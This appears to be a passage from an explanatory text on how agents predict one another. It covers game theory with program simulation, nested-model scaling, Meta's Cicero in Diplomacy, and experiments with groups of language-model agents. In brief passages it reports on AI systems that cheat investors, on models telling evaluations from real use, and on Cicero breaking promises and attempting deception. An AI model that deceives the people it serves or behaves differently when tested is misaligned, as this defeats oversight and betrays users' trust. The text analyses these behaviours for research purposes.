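Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agent, like the one with the oracle, consults a predictor whose predictions are already consistent with everyone using it, so it doesn't have to work through an endless chain of "she thinks that I think". They suggest that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another is a practical version of this predictor, because it gives an answer without simulating the chain. Reasoning explicitly through a few levels can still improve an imperfect prediction, though it takes more computation and adds no new information.

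### When one program can run another

If the other player is a program, the planner can run it to see what it does, and may not need to infer anything. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses when this helps.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told the AI to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

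Now Bobble shares enough code for Alice to test the AI at a cost of $7,000. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Alice earns the same on average whether she trusts blindly (0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 thousand dollars) or tests (0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25). Bobble also earns the same on average whether it cooperates or cheats, because cooperating earns $25,000 and cheating earns $150,000 only the one time in six that Alice doesn't test. Both are much better off than before, although the old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without testing, still exists.

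Alice tests just often enough that Bobble has nothing to gain from cheating. That rate doesn't depend on the price of the test, so a cheaper test wouldn't make her test more often. It would make Bobble cheat less often, and at $3,000 a test he would cheat only 3% of the time. If the test costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk away.

Simulation doesn't always help both sides. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both can gain when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In zero-sum games, only the simulator can gain. In other games, only the simulated player does, as in this one, where the first number in each cell is Row's payoff:

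| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row ordinarily expects left, plays down and gets 2. Suppose instead that Row always runs Column's program before choosing. Row will respond to left with down, which gives Column 1, and to right with up, which gives Column 2. Column's designer therefore makes the program play right, and Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Row would do better if everyone knew that it couldn't run the program first.

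Both sides can also lose if they can cooperate only when the simulated player keeps something private. For example, a company might refuse to send a negotiating program if the other side could run it and find out the company's lowest price, and both would then miss a deal that suited them.

These results assume that the program can't tell a test from the real game, and that the test reveals the exact move. The first assumption is doubtful for language models. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. The second assumption fails if the program makes random choices that nobody can reproduce. Running a copy of a language-model agent many times shows how often it cheats, but not whether it will cheat in the real game.

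That difference can remove the benefit. In the example, Alice should trust an AI that cheats up to 20% of the time, the rate at which she breaks even. If she can learn only the rate, Bobble can set it just below 20%. Her expected gain is then too small to cover the cost of the test, so she has no reason to run it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), by Kovařík and three co-authors, proves that in this setting simulation no longer helps both players in every trust game. It can still help if the simulator can vary how much she entrusts, for instance by investing only part of her savings.

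#### When both programs try it

If Ada's program runs Ben's to find out what it will do, and Ben's runs Ada's for the same reason, neither ever finishes. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that avoids this. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The chain always ends with a program cooperating outright, and each earlier program copies that move, so both players cooperate. With the same ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time against a program that always defects.

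*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies games in which the players first watch a simulation of their own situation together. The simulated players first watch another simulation, and so on, with a small chance of stopping at each level. The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, so the players can sustain cooperation as people do when they expect to meet again.

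### How the number of models grows

Each extra level multiplies the number of models even with one opponent, and more people make this much worse. With n agents in all, m possible types for each and d levels of depth, the innermost level contains (m × (n − 1))ᵈ models, because every model has to contain models of everyone else. With three types:

| Number of agents | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
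|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 18 | 324 | 5,832 |
| 25 | 72 | 5,184 | 373,248 |

The planner may also have to consider combinations of the other agents' types. If each agent can be one of three types, six agents have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, and 24 agents have about 280 billion.

Many of these models are duplicates if everyone of the same type and depth has the same beliefs. The planner can then compute each distinct model once and reuse it. For seven agents at depth 3, this takes 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 models instead of 5,832. The cognitive hierarchy similarly treats everyone at a given depth as interchangeable.

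Another shortcut is to model the group instead of its members. Suppose Grace wants to park in the emptier of two lots, and 24 colleagues are choosing too. They can choose in 16.8 million ways, but she only needs to predict how many will choose the north lot, which has 25 possible values. Ekhlas Sonu, Yingke Chen and Prashant Doshi used this idea in *Decision-Theoretic Planning Under Anonymity in Agent Populations* (2017) to let an agent with an interactive POMDP plan among more than a thousand others. The shortcut works only if it doesn't matter who makes which choice. If one colleague drives a van that takes up four spaces, Grace needs to model him separately.

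Counting people doesn't remove the problem of mutual prediction. If all 25 drivers use the same model and it predicts that the north lot will be emptier, they will all go north. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 of its 100 regulars turn up. If the regulars all share a forecast, they make it wrong by acting on it. When Arthur simulated regulars who used many different forecasting rules and kept whichever had worked lately, attendance fluctuated around 60. Predictions about a crowd can be roughly right if its members don't all predict in the same way.

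A planner can also limit itself to modelling the agents close enough to affect it. A driver on a motorway who watches the four nearest cars has 12 models at depth 1, however many other cars there are. But she may not anticipate a wave of braking that started half a mile ahead.

Shared norms, such as the rule of the road, can save more work than either. They stop saving work when a visitor follows a different norm or when people benefit from breaking the shared one.

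### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. Before each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. A player usually needs allies to advance, but promises are not binding. In 2022, a team at Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game with people, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*.

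Cicero starts with a network trained on human games, which predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. But imitation alone is easy to exploit, because a player could talk Cicero into expecting whatever suited him. Cicero therefore adjusts each prediction by how well the move would serve the player making it:

P(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

Here, τ is the move's probability from the human games, Q is its expected value to that player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. This is softmax choice with β = 1/λ, except that it weights each move by τ instead of weighting all moves equally.

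Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England has promised to stay out of the English Channel. In this invented example, England has a 0.2 chance of breaking the promise based on human data alone. Breaking it is worth 0.30 to England and keeping it is worth 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the weight for breaking the promise is 0.2 × e³ = 4.0 and the weight for keeping it is 0.8 × e² = 5.9, so the predicted chance that England breaks it rises to 0.40. With λ = 0.02, which makes England's interests count for much more, the chance rises to 0.97.

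The value of England's move depends on what the other six players do, so Cicero repeatedly recalculates each player's probabilities against everyone else's, without building separate nested models for each player. It searches for predictions that are consistent with each other, much like an equilibrium. It also keeps them close to human play, because agents that learn only from copies of themselves can adopt conventions that people don't share, as the Overcooked experiments showed.

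Cicero then uses these plans to decide what to say. For each conversation, it selects a move it intends to make and a move for the other player that would be both likely and useful. A language model writes a message to fit those moves. Filters discard messages that make no sense, don't fit the plan, or would probably lead other players to make moves that hurt Cicero. When a reply arrives, Cicero predicts and plans again. Each message is meant to match Cicero's plan when it is sent, but Cicero can still break a promise if its plan later changes.

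In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. However, it modelled only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how a lie or a favour might affect a relationship ten turns later.

#### How much was negotiation?

Later evidence suggests that strategy explains much of Cicero's success. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. The researchers conclude that its communication falls well short of that of the best human players.

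Another Meta program, Diplodocus, plays Diplomacy without messages and uses a similar planning method that stays close to human habits. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people in 2022, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. So a program can reach a very high level by predicting moves, without negotiating. The game rewards different skills with and without messages, so comparing the two programs doesn't show how many of Cicero's points came from talking. To measure that, researchers would have to vary what Cicero says while keeping its planner the same.

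Ordinary language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without Cicero's special training. Alexander Duffy and colleagues built software that lets them do so in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), and found that larger models played best, though smaller ones played adequately. The final score doesn't show whether a model that plays well is predicting its rivals, following general advice about the game, or both.

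### Groups of language-model agents

Simpler games make it easier to see whether agents adjust to one another. In Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), each agent in a group proposes a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all react alike will struggle with this. Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents each say 8. The total is 80, so each raises its number by 4, which brings the total to 120. If they all then lower their numbers by 4, the total returns to 80. They need to react differently, as Arthur's regulars did. In Riedl's experiment, groups without special instructions showed little coordination of this kind. Giving each agent its own personality produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told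 the agents to think about what the others might do, their differences began to complement each other in ways that served the goal.

Agents can also coordinate without modelling the group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up language-model agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a larger population. The whole population still settled on one name. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no preference between them at the start, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also get everyone else to adopt it.

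Conventions don't help when the agents need to know something specific about each other. For example, the EnactToM agent that named the right cabinet too late needed to realise that its partners didn't know what it knew.
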